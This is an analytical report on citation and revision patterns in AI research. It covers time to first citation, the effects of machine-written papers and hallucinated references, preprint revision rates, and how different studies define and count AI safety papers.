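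There is some historical support for this. Fewer scientists published during the two world wars, and papers from shortly before and during the wars were more likely to remain uncited after two years. Publication rose sharply after each war, and papers from its last two years were less likely to remain uncited. The average number of references per article almost doubled between 1980 and 2004, and Wallace and colleagues use this to explain why the uncited share kept falling even as growth in publication slowed.

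The model works well for whole areas of science, where differences between individual papers average out, but it would forecast waits for AI preprints poorly. The ICML submissions that Su and colleagues followed were cited much sooner than the model predicts, so a β estimated from a century of journal articles is probably much too low for them. The growth effect should still have the same direction.

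The small size of safety research is therefore a weaker reason to expect slow citation than it first appears. Few later papers were available to cite the 2020 safety papers in Silva's data, but few other safety papers competed with them for those citations. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers more than doubled each year on average. In the model, 8% of papers are still uncited after two years in a field that doubles every year, compared with 24% in a field that grows by 40% a year.

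Rapid growth in safety research should shorten the wait for a first citation to a safety paper, to the extent that safety researchers cite one another. It doesn't help a safety paper that depends on capability researchers for citations. Where it does help, safety papers should be cited sooner than capability papers even if readers find both equally useful, so equal waits could mean that safety work is being taken up more slowly.

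### How fast AI papers gather citations

AI has grown quickly, and its popular papers now collect citations much faster than they used to. Li and colleagues counted how many days each of the most-cited 20% of conference papers took to reach 100 citations. For computer vision, the average fell from about 1,100 days to 400 between 2010 and 2019. Across the five subfields they studied, it fell from 1,100 to 800. They suggest, but didn't test, that computer vision moved fastest because its researchers share standard test datasets, which let them quickly check and build on new methods.

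Some of the acceleration may come from the measurement method. It excludes papers that hadn't reached 100 citations, which makes recent groups look faster, just as leaving out uncited papers does. The bias is strongest in the latest years, so it affects the fall between 2010 and 2019 less.

Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues counted from formal publication, while more AI researchers posted preprints as the decade went on. A paper that had 30 citations before its conference needed only 70 more to reach 100. The measured wait would have shortened even if readers had taken as long as before to cite each new preprint.

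A paper's hundredth citation also depends on different things from its first. Among computer systems papers with at least ten citations, the first citation took an average of 6.2 months, the second took another 2.9, and the tenth came 1.9 months after the ninth. Papers become easier to find once other papers cite them, so later citations could come much faster while the first still took about as long.

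The age of the works that papers cite also indicates how quickly a field cites new research. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) studied papers on reward models, which score an AI system's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. The works cited in reward-model papers from 2025 were 3.6 years old on average, and 62% of the citations went to papers less than two years old. In papers on evaluation metrics, which also score a system's output but mainly to measure its performance, the average was 5.0 years and the share was 47%.

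When authors devote more of their references to recent papers, those papers should get their first citations sooner. A paper that authors overlook at first may also be less likely to be cited later, because they will have moved on to newer work. Gehrmann found that in reward-model research, the share of references to papers over three years old had been dropping sharply every year.

A reference list can be young even if authors don't prefer new work, because most papers in a fast-growing field are new. If a field grows by 63% a year, about 62% of its papers are less than two years old, so authors who picked from them at random would produce the same share that Gehrmann found. The comparison is rough because reward-model papers also cite a lot of work from outside their field, but it shows how much growth alone could explain.

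Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Papers with industry funding cited newer work than papers with no declared funding, but they also disproportionately cited other industry-funded papers. A recent safety paper from a university might therefore benefit less from this preference for newer work than a paper from a large company.

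### What machine-written papers do to the clock

Since late 2025, AI systems have been able to do much of the work of writing a paper, which could greatly increase the number of references. arXiv's notice *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

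The cap had no visible effect at first. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, counted 31,672 submissions by 23 October, 14% more than in all of October 2025. *Times Higher Education* (November 2026) later reported 42,152 for the full month, a record. In mathematics, the field with the largest surge, fewer than a quarter of September's papers had an author with three or more papers that month. Most of the increase came from additional authors with one or two papers each, whom the cap doesn't limit.

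For AI papers, the timing of the growth in submissions matters more than its total size. Contaldi found that submissions listed under arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew by 47% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. Growth then continued at about that pace, with no extra jump in 2026. The jump came in other fields. Mathematics submissions more than doubled between September 2025 and September 2026, but a safety paper is unlikely to get its first citation from the extra papers in number theory. AI authors may well use the same tools, but submission counts don't show that the tools have added citing papers beyond AI's existing growth.

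AI tools can also shorten the wait without adding any papers, because part of the wait is time spent writing the citing paper. For Contaldi's own study, an AI model collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi estimates that this work would otherwise have taken at least a working week. The finished paper, dated 27 October, cites arXiv's notice of 1 October. Saving a few days matters more when a first citation takes one or two months than when it takes nine.

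The number of single-author papers in mathematics rose by 70% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while the number with several authors rose by 33%. If AI tools lead more people to work alone, the average paper will have fewer authors who might cite it in later work, which may delay its first citation.

### How AI changes reference lists

The effect on waiting times also depends on which papers AI-assisted authors cite. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 authors and scored their abstracts for resemblance to AI-written text. They compared authors whose abstracts showed fewer signs of AI than predicted with those whose abstracts showed at least as many as predicted.

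Authors with more signs of AI use cited newer work and returned less often to sources they had cited before, which leaves more room in their reference lists for new papers. The average age of their references fell from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.01 years in 2025–2026, while the other group's average stayed at about 10.5.

But the groups already differed before the tools became widespread. The gap in reference age was 0.75 years before 2023 and 1.59 years by 2025–2026. AI tools can therefore explain at most the growth in the gap, and other changes in the two groups' work may explain some of that. Chen and colleagues also couldn't observe which tools the authors used, and an author who asks a model to polish an abstract may still choose every reference without it.

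Invented references are better evidence that authors let a language model choose what to cite. Models sometimes produce a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist, and some authors don't check. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in several databases and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before language models were widely used. They estimated that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv.

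The estimate depends heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked about 97 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for a biomedical archive. The *Lancet* study checked only references with a standard identification number, which an invented reference may well lack. Its coverage also began in 2023, when the problem was smaller.

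Smaller studies confirm that invented references have reached computing research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) checked a sample of 50 AI survey papers and found 13 invented references, all in four papers. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had concluded that invented references were spread thinly over many papers. Both findings could be right, because a survey with hundreds of references can contain several invented ones and still be almost entirely accurate.

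An entirely invented reference has almost no direct effect on waiting times, because it cites no real paper and losing 0.39% of references would barely change the uncited share in the lottery model. A partly invented reference can do more harm. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, found one with a real title and conference but the wrong authors. A database that matches references by title could count it as a citation of the real paper, so an uncited paper could get its first citation from someone who had never seen it.

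The more important finding is that the models' invented references tend to credit prominent authors. When Zhao and colleagues could link an invented reference to a real author, that author had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors, though the evidence for this was weaker. Because these genuine references far outnumber the invented ones, even a slight lean among them could affect many more papers.

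### Where the extra references go

As the number of citing papers grows, every paper could get its first citation earlier, or the extra references could all go to a few famous papers. The lottery model can represent both cases because β measures how many references reach papers more or less at random. If the number of references doubles and β stays at 0.014, the uncited share in the constant field falls from 43% to 19%, but it stays at 43% if every extra reference goes to an already famous paper.

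The effect is probably somewhere in between, and it changes over time. Suppose a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year suddenly doubles its output. The extra 1,000 papers each year are machine-written, and they cite little-known recent papers half as often as other papers do.

| When the paper appears | Citable papers that year | Lottery citations per paper in two years | Uncited after two years |
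|---|---|---|---|
| Long before the surge | 1,000 | 0.84 | 43% |
| Just before the surge | 1,000 | 1.26 | 28% |
| After output has settled at 2,000 a year | 2,000 | 0.63 | 53% |

Papers published just before the surge keep their usual citations and gain 50% more from the machine-written papers. Papers published afterward compete with twice as many others. Once the field stops growing, its larger size no longer helps, but the machine-written papers still cite famous work disproportionately.

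Existing authors could produce the same result without a surge. If half of them handed their literature searches to a model with this preference, the uncited share would rise from 43% to 53%, even with the same number of papers and references. The average number of citations per paper wouldn't change, so only a measure that includes uncited papers would reveal the problem.

Nobody can yet fill in this table with measured values for AI research. Zhao and colleagues measured which authors receive credit, but the model requires data on how often references go to uncited papers, and a prominent author's newest paper may be uncited too. If AI-assisted authors cite newer work, as Chen and colleagues found, and also favor well-known names, new papers from famous researchers could get their first citations sooner while papers from unknown researchers wait longer. The funder's thirty papers could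 then have very different waits depending on who wrote them, even if the work is equally good.

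## How often preprints are revised, and why

Only a paper's authors can revise it, while its first citation depends on other researchers. Revisions could therefore show whether authors respond when somebody finds a problem in their work, but preprint servers record when a paper changed much better than why it changed.

### What the servers keep

*Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), a set of questions and answers about arXiv, explains that all versions of a paper share one identifier, and that a link without a version number leads to the latest. A citation that uses such a link doesn't show which version the citing author read. If v3 of the invented detector paper gives a lower main figure than earlier versions, a reader who follows an older citation will find the lower figure and may think the citing paper misreported it.

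Almost any change to an announced paper creates a new version. Under the rules in *To replace an article*, even an edit to the comments field does. The only exceptions are adding a journal reference, a report number or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Authors who spot a mistake within hours of submitting can usually fix it without the change appearing in the version history.

Two versions under one identifier may also have little in common. *Submission Version Availability* describes authors who attempt a famous proof several times and post each attempt as a version of the same record, even if the content changes entirely. Surveys also accumulate versions when their authors update them every year. When authors merge two short papers into a long one, they replace one of the originals with it and withdraw the other.

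The comments field is the only place on arXiv where authors explain a replacement, and they can write anything there or nothing. Bedin (2026), in *The Preprint Evolution*, used this field to sort a decade of astronomy preprints by publication status. For preprints posted between January and August 2026, authors reported journal acceptance in the comments of 40.9%, marked 16.8% as drafts, and gave no status for 42.3%. Because so many authors leave out publication status, an analyst can't expect the field to explain most revisions. The interface Bedin used to download the data also returns only the current comment, so an explanation of v2 may be missing once v3 is posted.

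The reasons for withdrawals are better documented. *Withdrawing an article*, another arXiv help page, tells authors to give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers and the reasons given for them in a dataset called WithdrarXiv. These were only about half a percent of the papers on arXiv at the time, and some authors withdraw papers for harmless reasons, such as merging them with another paper. In a simple revision rate, a withdrawal for a fatal error counts the same as a corrected typo, since each adds one version.

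bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology, has similar rules. According to bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), a withdrawal creates a new version with a statement of the reason, and readers can still open the original manuscript. Since August 2023, the title in the database record has also begun with "Withdrawn:", which warns readers who find the paper through a search engine.

OpenReview, a website where many AI conferences run their peer review, has more useful labels. *How to check the difference between revisions*, a guide for one machine-learning journal, shows a public history of changes to the file and its metadata. Entries have names such as "Camera Ready Revision", the usual term for the final copy of an accepted paper, so an analyst can identify these uploads by name. But the documentation page *introduction to edits* shows that each edit has its own list of permitted readers,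 so outsiders may see fewer changes than the conference organizers do.

### How many preprints have a second version

Between a quarter and a half of preprints have at least one later version, depending on the server and on which papers an analyst includes.

| Preprints | Date of count | Share with a later version |
|---|---|---|
| All of arXiv, about 1.2 million papers | 2016 | 35% |
| arXiv computer science papers from 2008–2017 that later reached publication | 2019 | 39.5% |
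| arXiv computer science papers from 2008–2017 that didn't | 2019 | 27% |
| All of bioRxiv, 117,525 papers | 2021 | 27% |
| arXiv language-processing papers from January–September 2026 that name a conference, about 1,800 papers | 2026 | 44% |

*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (Klein, Farb and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure for all of arXiv, and its 2016 version reported the same share. The two computer science figures come from Lin and colleagues. About 77% of the preprints they studied were published, so the overall rate was roughly 37%, close to the rate for all of arXiv.

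*Over and Over*, a post on the blog quantixed, counted 31,333 revised preprints on bioRxiv. Authors had revised 71% of these only once, but one was on its 25th version. On arXiv, Lin and colleagues found that about 1% of computer science preprints had more than five versions. They attribute this low share to arXiv's policy of leaving revisions after the fifth version out of its daily emails, which removes one reason to post them.

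The 2026 figure comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), a study of a phrase that AI writing tools overuse. The study collected papers whose comments named a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), for example "Accepted to ACL 2026". Authors who post before acceptance can add such a note only by creating a new version, so the sample favors revised papers. The 44% is therefore probably too high for language-processing preprints in general, even though authors had had little time to revise the September papers.

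Klein and colleagues' own sample shows a similar effect. They matched about 12,000 arXiv preprints with published journal articles, and 58% of the preprints they compared had more than one version, versus 35% of all arXiv preprints. Over half of the matched articles came from a single physics journal, so its authors' revision habits may explain some of the difference.

The 35% figure is now ten years old, and the latest large study of arXiv's records doesn't update it. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, analyzed metadata for the whole server, which held 3.2 million papers by October 2026, but counted authors, not revisions. The same records include version histories, so someone could calculate a current rate from them.

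### Why a revision rate needs a fixed window

Revision is censored in the same way as first citation, so a rate that pools old and new papers will be lower for the group with more recent papers. Suppose that in both safety and capability research, 20% of preprints have a second version after six months and 40% after two years. If more of the safety preprints are recent, safety will have a lower overall revision rate even though researchers in both fields revise at the same pace.

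| Field | Papers six months old | Papers two years old | Revised so far | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 100 | 100 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 30% |
| Safety | 160 | 40 | 32 + 16 = 48 | 24% |

Both groups of papers have a 20% revision rate within six months of posting. The safety researchers seem slower to revise their work only because the two groups of papers differ in age.

People who follow arXiv made a similar mistake in early 2026, when the number of revisions seemed to have jumped within about a month. An AI-generated analysis also found the jump and suggested that authors were using AI tools to revise their papers. Fowlie (2026) doubted this and simulated a server where authors always posted about 250 papers a month and replaced each one about six months later. The simulated data had the same jump at the end.

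The jump appears because the data list each paper once, under the date of its latest version. Earlier months include only papers that haven't been revised since, while the most recent months also include new papers that will be revised later. Analysts can avoid this error by using the date of every version.

The length of the window matters too. The detector paper's v1 appeared on 8 May and its v2 on 9 November, so a six-month window would miss the revision by one day. For AI papers, a one-year window would usually be long enough to include a conference's final-copy deadline, but the analyst would have to leave out every paper less than a year old, including most of the ones the funder wants to judge next spring. She could instead draw a Kaplan–Meier curve with first revisions in place of first citations, which uses the newer papers for as long as she has observed them.

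### What leads authors to post a new version

Peer review probably accounts for much of the difference in revision between published and unpublished preprints. Lin and colleagues suggest that repeated revision may improve a paper and make acceptance more likely, or that authors may revise because a journal or conference has accepted the paper and they want the public copy to match. Both could be true, and we can't tell them apart by counting versions. Authors also revised 27% of the papers that were never published, so uploads of accepted copies can't explain all revisions.

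A venue can also make revision almost universal. At the journal eLife, which publishes preprints together with their reviews, only 3.6% of final versions had not been revised. Nearly 80% had been revised once and 16% twice. A biology preprint reviewed there would almost certainly count as revised, whether or not anyone found an important mistake in it.

Reviewers ask for many kinds of change. In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, Stephen (2021) classified 1,430 reviewer comments on 40 social science papers that had both a preprint and a published version. About 31% concerned methods, 30% theory and 29% the writing. The published versions were usually longer than the preprints but used similar vocabulary.

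Stephen also found that 20.9% of the citations she compared had been added during review. Such additions can make the time to first citation look too short. Suppose another group posts a paper in June and adds a reference to the detector paper in its December version. If the database dates the citation by the group's v1, it will record a first citation six months too early. An analyst would need the reference list of each version to catch the error.

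Authors may also add experiments or data. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) found that about 23% of the biomedical papers it examined gained or lost significant content in their figures between the preprint and the journal article. A reviewer may have demanded a new experiment, or the authors may already have been running it when they posted the preprint.

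Changes to the author list seem to cause few revisions. Alsudais followed 435,268 papers that had a single author in April 2022 and found that only 511 had gained another by April 2026. That comparison misses changes to papers that started with more than one author. Brierley and colleagues compared full author lists and found no change in over 85% of the papers they studied.

Many early revisions are probably minor repairs. On bioRxiv, quantixed found a large spike in revisions in the first month after posting and suggested that authors were adding missing acknowledgments or fixing badly formatted figures. For revised preprints without a journal publication, the median time from the first version to the latest was 68 days. It rose to 132 days after quantixed excluded preprints whose latest version came within ten days of the first. The ten-day cutoff is a guess, though, and it would also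 exclude preprints revised in the first week to fix a serious error.

Conference deadlines lead to revisions even when nobody outside the review process has read the paper. Authors who post a paper in the week they submit it often keep working on ideas they didn't have time to include. Reviewers then ask for more experiments. Many authors upload the final copy to arXiv if the paper is accepted, and after a rejection they may post the version they reformat for the next conference. Reviewers read the paper only because the conference assigned it to them, so these revisions are poor evidence that the field is using or testing the result.

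Uploading the final copy after a conference accepts a paper can create a large gap in revision rates between fields that correct errors equally well. Suppose readers find problems that lead authors to revise 10% of preprints in each of two fields. In the first field, conferences accept 70% of preprints, and authors upload the final copy for 40% of those, which adds a new version to 28% of all preprints. If the two causes are independent, the share with at least one revision is 1 − (0.90 × 0.72), or 35%. In the second field, conferences accept only 30% of preprints, so the same 40% upload rate adds a new version to 12%, and the revision rate is 1 − (0.90 × 0.88), or 21%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in acceptance rates.

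### How much changes

The easiest way to measure a revision is to compare the old and new versions automatically. One common measure, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Another, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in the two texts and ignores word order. Analysts usually scale both measures so that 1 means the texts are identical.

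Klein and colleagues found little change by either measure. When they compared the latest arXiv version with the journal article, 80% of the main texts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Character-based scores were lower, with 34% above 0.9 and another 51% between 0.8 and 0.9. When they used v1 instead, the share of papers with a character-based score above 0.9 fell by about 15 percentage points, but cosine similarity barely changed. Authors evidently reworded their papers between versions without changing the subject matter.

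But a small edit can change a paper's main result. Suppose the detector paper has a 1,200-character abstract, and its authors correct the share of false answers it catches, changing 80% to 60%. This replaces one character, so the similarity is 1 − 1/1,200, or 99.9%. Stephen's cosine similarity method removes all numbers first, so it would give a score of exactly 1.

Brierley and colleagues studied 184 papers that first appeared on bioRxiv or its medical counterpart, medRxiv, and that journals had published by the end of April 2020. Four annotators compared each preprint's abstract with the journal version and marked every change in meaning. A main conclusion had changed distinctly in 7.2% of the abstracts unrelated to COVID-19 and in 17.2% of those about it. Only one of the 184 abstracts contradicted its earlier version. Over half slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion, and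 most of the rest had no meaningful change.

The study itself changed before journal publication. Its 2021 preprint, whose abstract Price (2021) reprinted in *New Preprint*, had a different title and gave the two shares as 6% and 15%. Both figures were higher in the journal version, which still concluded that most changes did not alter a paper's overall message.

The annotators also confirmed that the number of changed characters is a poor guide to how much an abstract's meaning changed. Some heavily rearranged abstracts made the same claims as before, while others had major changes to their conclusions with very few edits.

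These percentages don't apply directly to AI preprints. Only 3% to 4% of the preprints posted in the study period had reached a journal by its end, so the sample consists of unusually fast publications. The changes may have come from journal reviewers, colleagues, online comments or the authors' own further work. The study compared the first preprint with the journal article, so some of the changes may never have appeared on the preprint server. Lin and colleagues likewise found computer scientists who had published a paper under a new title without updating the arXiv copy, so a paper that stays at v1 on arXiv may have changed considerably elsewhere.

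### Comparing versions sentence by sentence

The most detailed source on revisions of AI papers is *CASIMIR* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from OpenReview. It contains successive versions of 15,646 papers from 29 conferences, mostly in machine learning, robotics, language processing and computer vision. It has 36,733 pairs of consecutive versions and includes the peer reviews.

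The first step is to convert each PDF to plain text, remove the bibliography, and replace every equation, figure and table with a tag. A program called Bertalign then matches each sentence in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one. Next, a file-comparison tool marks the words that differ within each matched pair. Finally, a trained classifier labels each edit as a change to content, grammar, format or language, where "language" means rewording for clarity or style.

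Suppose the sentence "The detector catches 80% of false answers" in v2 of the detector paper becomes "The detector catches 60% of false answers" in v3. Bertalign would match the two sentences, the comparison tool would mark the changed number, and the classifier should label the edit as content. An analyst could then search thousands of papers for edits of this kind. If the percentage appeared only in a table, both versions would contain the same tag and the comparison would miss the correction.

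Across the dataset, 42% of edits were to content, 23% to grammar, 20% to format and 15% to language. The median pair of versions had 74 edits. Content edits were more common toward the end of papers, where authors tend to add results, appendices and limitations. Among papers with five versions, each revision changed less of the text than the one before.

The 42% overstates how often authors changed their findings. Jourdan and colleagues noticed that many "content" edits heavily reworded a sentence without adding new information. In a manual check of 369 sentences, Bertalign's matches were right about 90% of the time and the classifier's labels about 81%. Some of the "format" edits may be errors from converting the PDFs.

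CASIMIR includes only papers with at least two versions, so it can't be used to estimate how often papers are revised. It does show that an analyst who looks only at arXiv could miss revisions. Its papers average about 3.5 versions, and it has a higher share of content edits than an earlier dataset built from arXiv. Jourdan and colleagues attribute this to OpenReview having earlier drafts, whereas authors tend to post on arXiv when a paper is closer to its final form.

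### What a high or low revision rate could mean

A field may have a high revision rate because readers examine its papers closely, because authors post careless first drafts, or because its conferences require updated copies. A low rate may occur because the work is sound, because readers pay it little attention, or because authors usually post only one version. These explanations predict different patterns in the revision records.

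| Revision rate | Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Close scrutiny | Authors change results soon after an outside criticism or failed replication, and mention it |
| High | Careless first drafts | Authors fix many mistakes within days, before outsiders could have checked the work |
| High | Venue routine | New versions cluster around final-copy deadlines and rarely change results |
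| Low | Sound work | Independent checks find few errors |
| Low | Neglect | Independent checks find errors that nobody reported or that authors left in place |
| Low | A culture of posting once | Authors post corrections elsewhere, or rarely update their preprints on any topic |

Dates are the easiest of these to check. For NeurIPS papers, an analyst could compare the number of new versions in the weeks around the deadline for final copies with the number in a typical week, then look separately at revisions outside those weeks. This would exclude many routine uploads, but not all, since some authors post their final copy months late.

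If scrutiny causes revisions, papers that attract more attention should change more. Brierley and colleagues found some evidence of this. After adjusting for the paper's age and whether it concerned COVID-19, they estimated that preprints with the most heavily rewritten abstracts had been cited at about four times the rate of those with unchanged abstracts. But the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 15 times, and citations had no clear association with how much the annotators thought the meaning had changed. Readers' attention may have prompted authors to rewrite, or authors may have put more effort into papers that were already popular.

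An analyst would have to read the changes to tell a careless field from a carefully examined one. If a correction came within three days of posting, the authors probably found the error themselves. If it came two weeks after another group published a failed replication, and the new version's acknowledgments name that group, outside scrutiny is a much better explanation. An analyst can run a similar test with the reviews in CASIMIR by checking whether a new experiment in the second version is one that a reviewer asked for.

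Low revision rates are harder to explain from version histories, because an unrevised paper has no changes to examine. It would help to compare how often the same researchers revise their safety and capability papers. If they revise both equally often, a gap between the fields probably comes from differences in who works in each. If they revise their safety papers less, the cause is more likely something about the topic, its readers or its publication venues.

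Even a perfect count of corrections wouldn't show how many papers are still wrong. Suppose two fields each have 100 preprints, and authors in each field correct errors in eight of them, a correction rate of 8%. If ten papers originally had errors in the first field and 30 did in the second, two remain wrong in the first and 22 in the second. To tell the two fields apart, somebody has to check a random sample of the papers, including ones that nobody has criticized.

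## What citation studies of AI safety research have found

No study has yet measured time to first citation or revision rates for AI safety research. Existing studies count papers or citations, or trace co-authorship. They give some clues about uptake, but each defines safety research differently, and the choice of definition can change the findings.

### How much AI research counts as safety

The largest dataset comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find articles on anything commonly linked to AI safety, security or related concerns. The model sometimes includes irrelevant articles, so ETO treats the figures as estimates. The estimates exclude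 private research and articles published only in Chinese.

Conference papers are a smaller sample and easier to check. Silva found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 from ten conferences, using the narrow definition described earlier. A separate tracker, released online in 2026, covers the papers accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A language model read each title and abstract and labeled 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as safety research. Safety research rose from 0.3% of the papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS.

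Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both lists.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Their definition covers reliability as well as safety, both before and after a product's release.

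| Study | What counts as safety research | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Anything commonly linked to AI safety or security | All English-language AI research, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | About 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Keyword matches, including robustness and explainability | 102,329 from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | 2.8%, or 3.4% with the mixed papers |
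| Silva | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Conference tracker | Misalignment and other risks from the most advanced systems | 55,794 from three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 9,439 from eleven institutions, 2020–2025 | 1,178 | 12.5% |

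ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety but reports the smallest share of safety papers, probably because it measures that share against all AI research, not just papers from leading conferences or institutions. The reported share therefore depends on both the definition and the papers searched.

Two studies can also report similar shares for very different sets of papers. Silva compared the labels on papers that appear in both Silva's study and Roytburg and Miller's. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, only 27.3% counted as safety under Silva's definition. Silva put 31.0% under reliability and explanation, which covers topics such as measuring a model's uncertainty, and 32.1% under general machine learning. Some papers in the general group used safety terms in another sense. The two studies agreed much more on ethics, where Silva gave 81.1% of the papers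 the same label. If somebody measured waiting times for Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, the result might not hold for Silva's.

The conference datasets contain little work on some of the topics most closely tied to catastrophic risk. The tracker includes nine papers on control (ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) and five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, to study it). Silva found two on control and three on model organisms. Company publications show the same gap. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. One was about model organisms and none was about control.

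Some of this work appears as preprints, reports or forum posts that these datasets leave out. Conference data mostly cover other topics. In Silva's sample, 72% of safety papers were about interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

The mix of topics has also changed. Research on understanding models fell from 55.9% of Silva's safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while theoretical work on AI agents fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are imprecise because they are based on only 34 papers. But if theory papers take longer to receive a first citation than red-teaming papers do, safety research overall could seem to be getting cited sooner just because less of it is theory.

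### What a high average hides

In ETO's data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. This seems to be evidence against the hypothesis that the field takes up safety results slowly, but it is weak because a few famous articles may have received most of the citations.

Newer figures in ETO's Research Almanac, for 2019 to 2024, show that citations are unevenly distributed. The 11,829 safety articles with American authors average 48.1 citations. ETO's separate list of highly cited articles includes 1,643 with American authors, which average 235.3. These averages imply that about 14% of the American articles have 68% of the citations, and that the other 10,186 average about 18 each. The new figures don't include an average for all AI research, so they can't be used to update the comparison between 28 and 16.

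Citations after the first raise a group's mean citation count but don't change the time to first citation. In ETO's data, safety papers average 28 citations and capability papers 16. Ten safety papers would have that average if one had 235 citations and the other nine had five each. If ten capability papers had 16 each, those nine safety papers would have fewer citations than any of them, and their first citations could easily have come later.

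ETO's averages also combine articles of different ages. Articles with Indian authors average only 13 citations, but their number grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, so many have had little time to be cited. Age probably doesn't explain why safety articles average more citations than AI articles in general. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, and if it grew faster than AI research as a whole, safety articles would be newer on average, which would lower their citation counts.

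Part of safety's citation lead may come from who writes the articles. ETO found that Chinese organizations were less prominent in safety research than in AI research overall. In the newer figures, safety articles with Chinese authors average 35.5 citations, compared with 48.1 for those with American authors. If the same difference exists across AI research, safety articles would average more citations even if readers had no particular interest in the subject. Comparing safety and other AI articles from the same institutions could test this.

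*Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) used a narrower search, covering publications in Scopus from 1995 to June 2025, and counted 3,971 citations in total. ETO's figures imply about 1.26 million, more than 300 times as many.

Citations are just as unevenly distributed in Azmi and colleagues' smaller dataset as in ETO's. They report a g-index of 46, which means that the 46 most-cited papers together have at least 46², or 2,116, citations, more than half of the total. Recent growth may add to the imbalance, since 81.58% of the publications came from the last five years and many had little time to be cited.

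### Why company papers lead

Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers averaged 78 citations at the companies they studied and 22 at the universities. OpenAI had the highest average, 278, and no university averaged more than 30. These averages divide the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half a paper and half of its citations.

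These averages cover all generative AI papers. In safety and reliability research, Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the six universities. They then accounted for topic, in case the companies worked on more popular ones, and a company paper still had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%.

But OpenAI's figures seem to leave out its most important paper on learning from human feedback, which describes training language models to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues note the apparent omission and say the paper has about 13,000 citations. Their data include an earlier version that OpenAI published under another title, but no citation count for it. Including the paper's citations would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470. The paper also has more citations than all 607 of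 MIT's papers combined, which are credited with 12,276. Omitting a paper with this many citations could badly distort a comparison of averages, but would barely change the median wait for a first citation, because the paper would count as only one among many.

A dataset compiled in 2026 focuses more closely on safety research, with 521 papers and blog posts from yearly reviews of technical safety work, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Its author found citation counts for 409 of them and divided each count by the paper's age in years. The top quarter had at least 45.8 citations a year. Authors from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, contributed to 36.3% of the work with known affiliations but to 52.0% of the highly cited papers.

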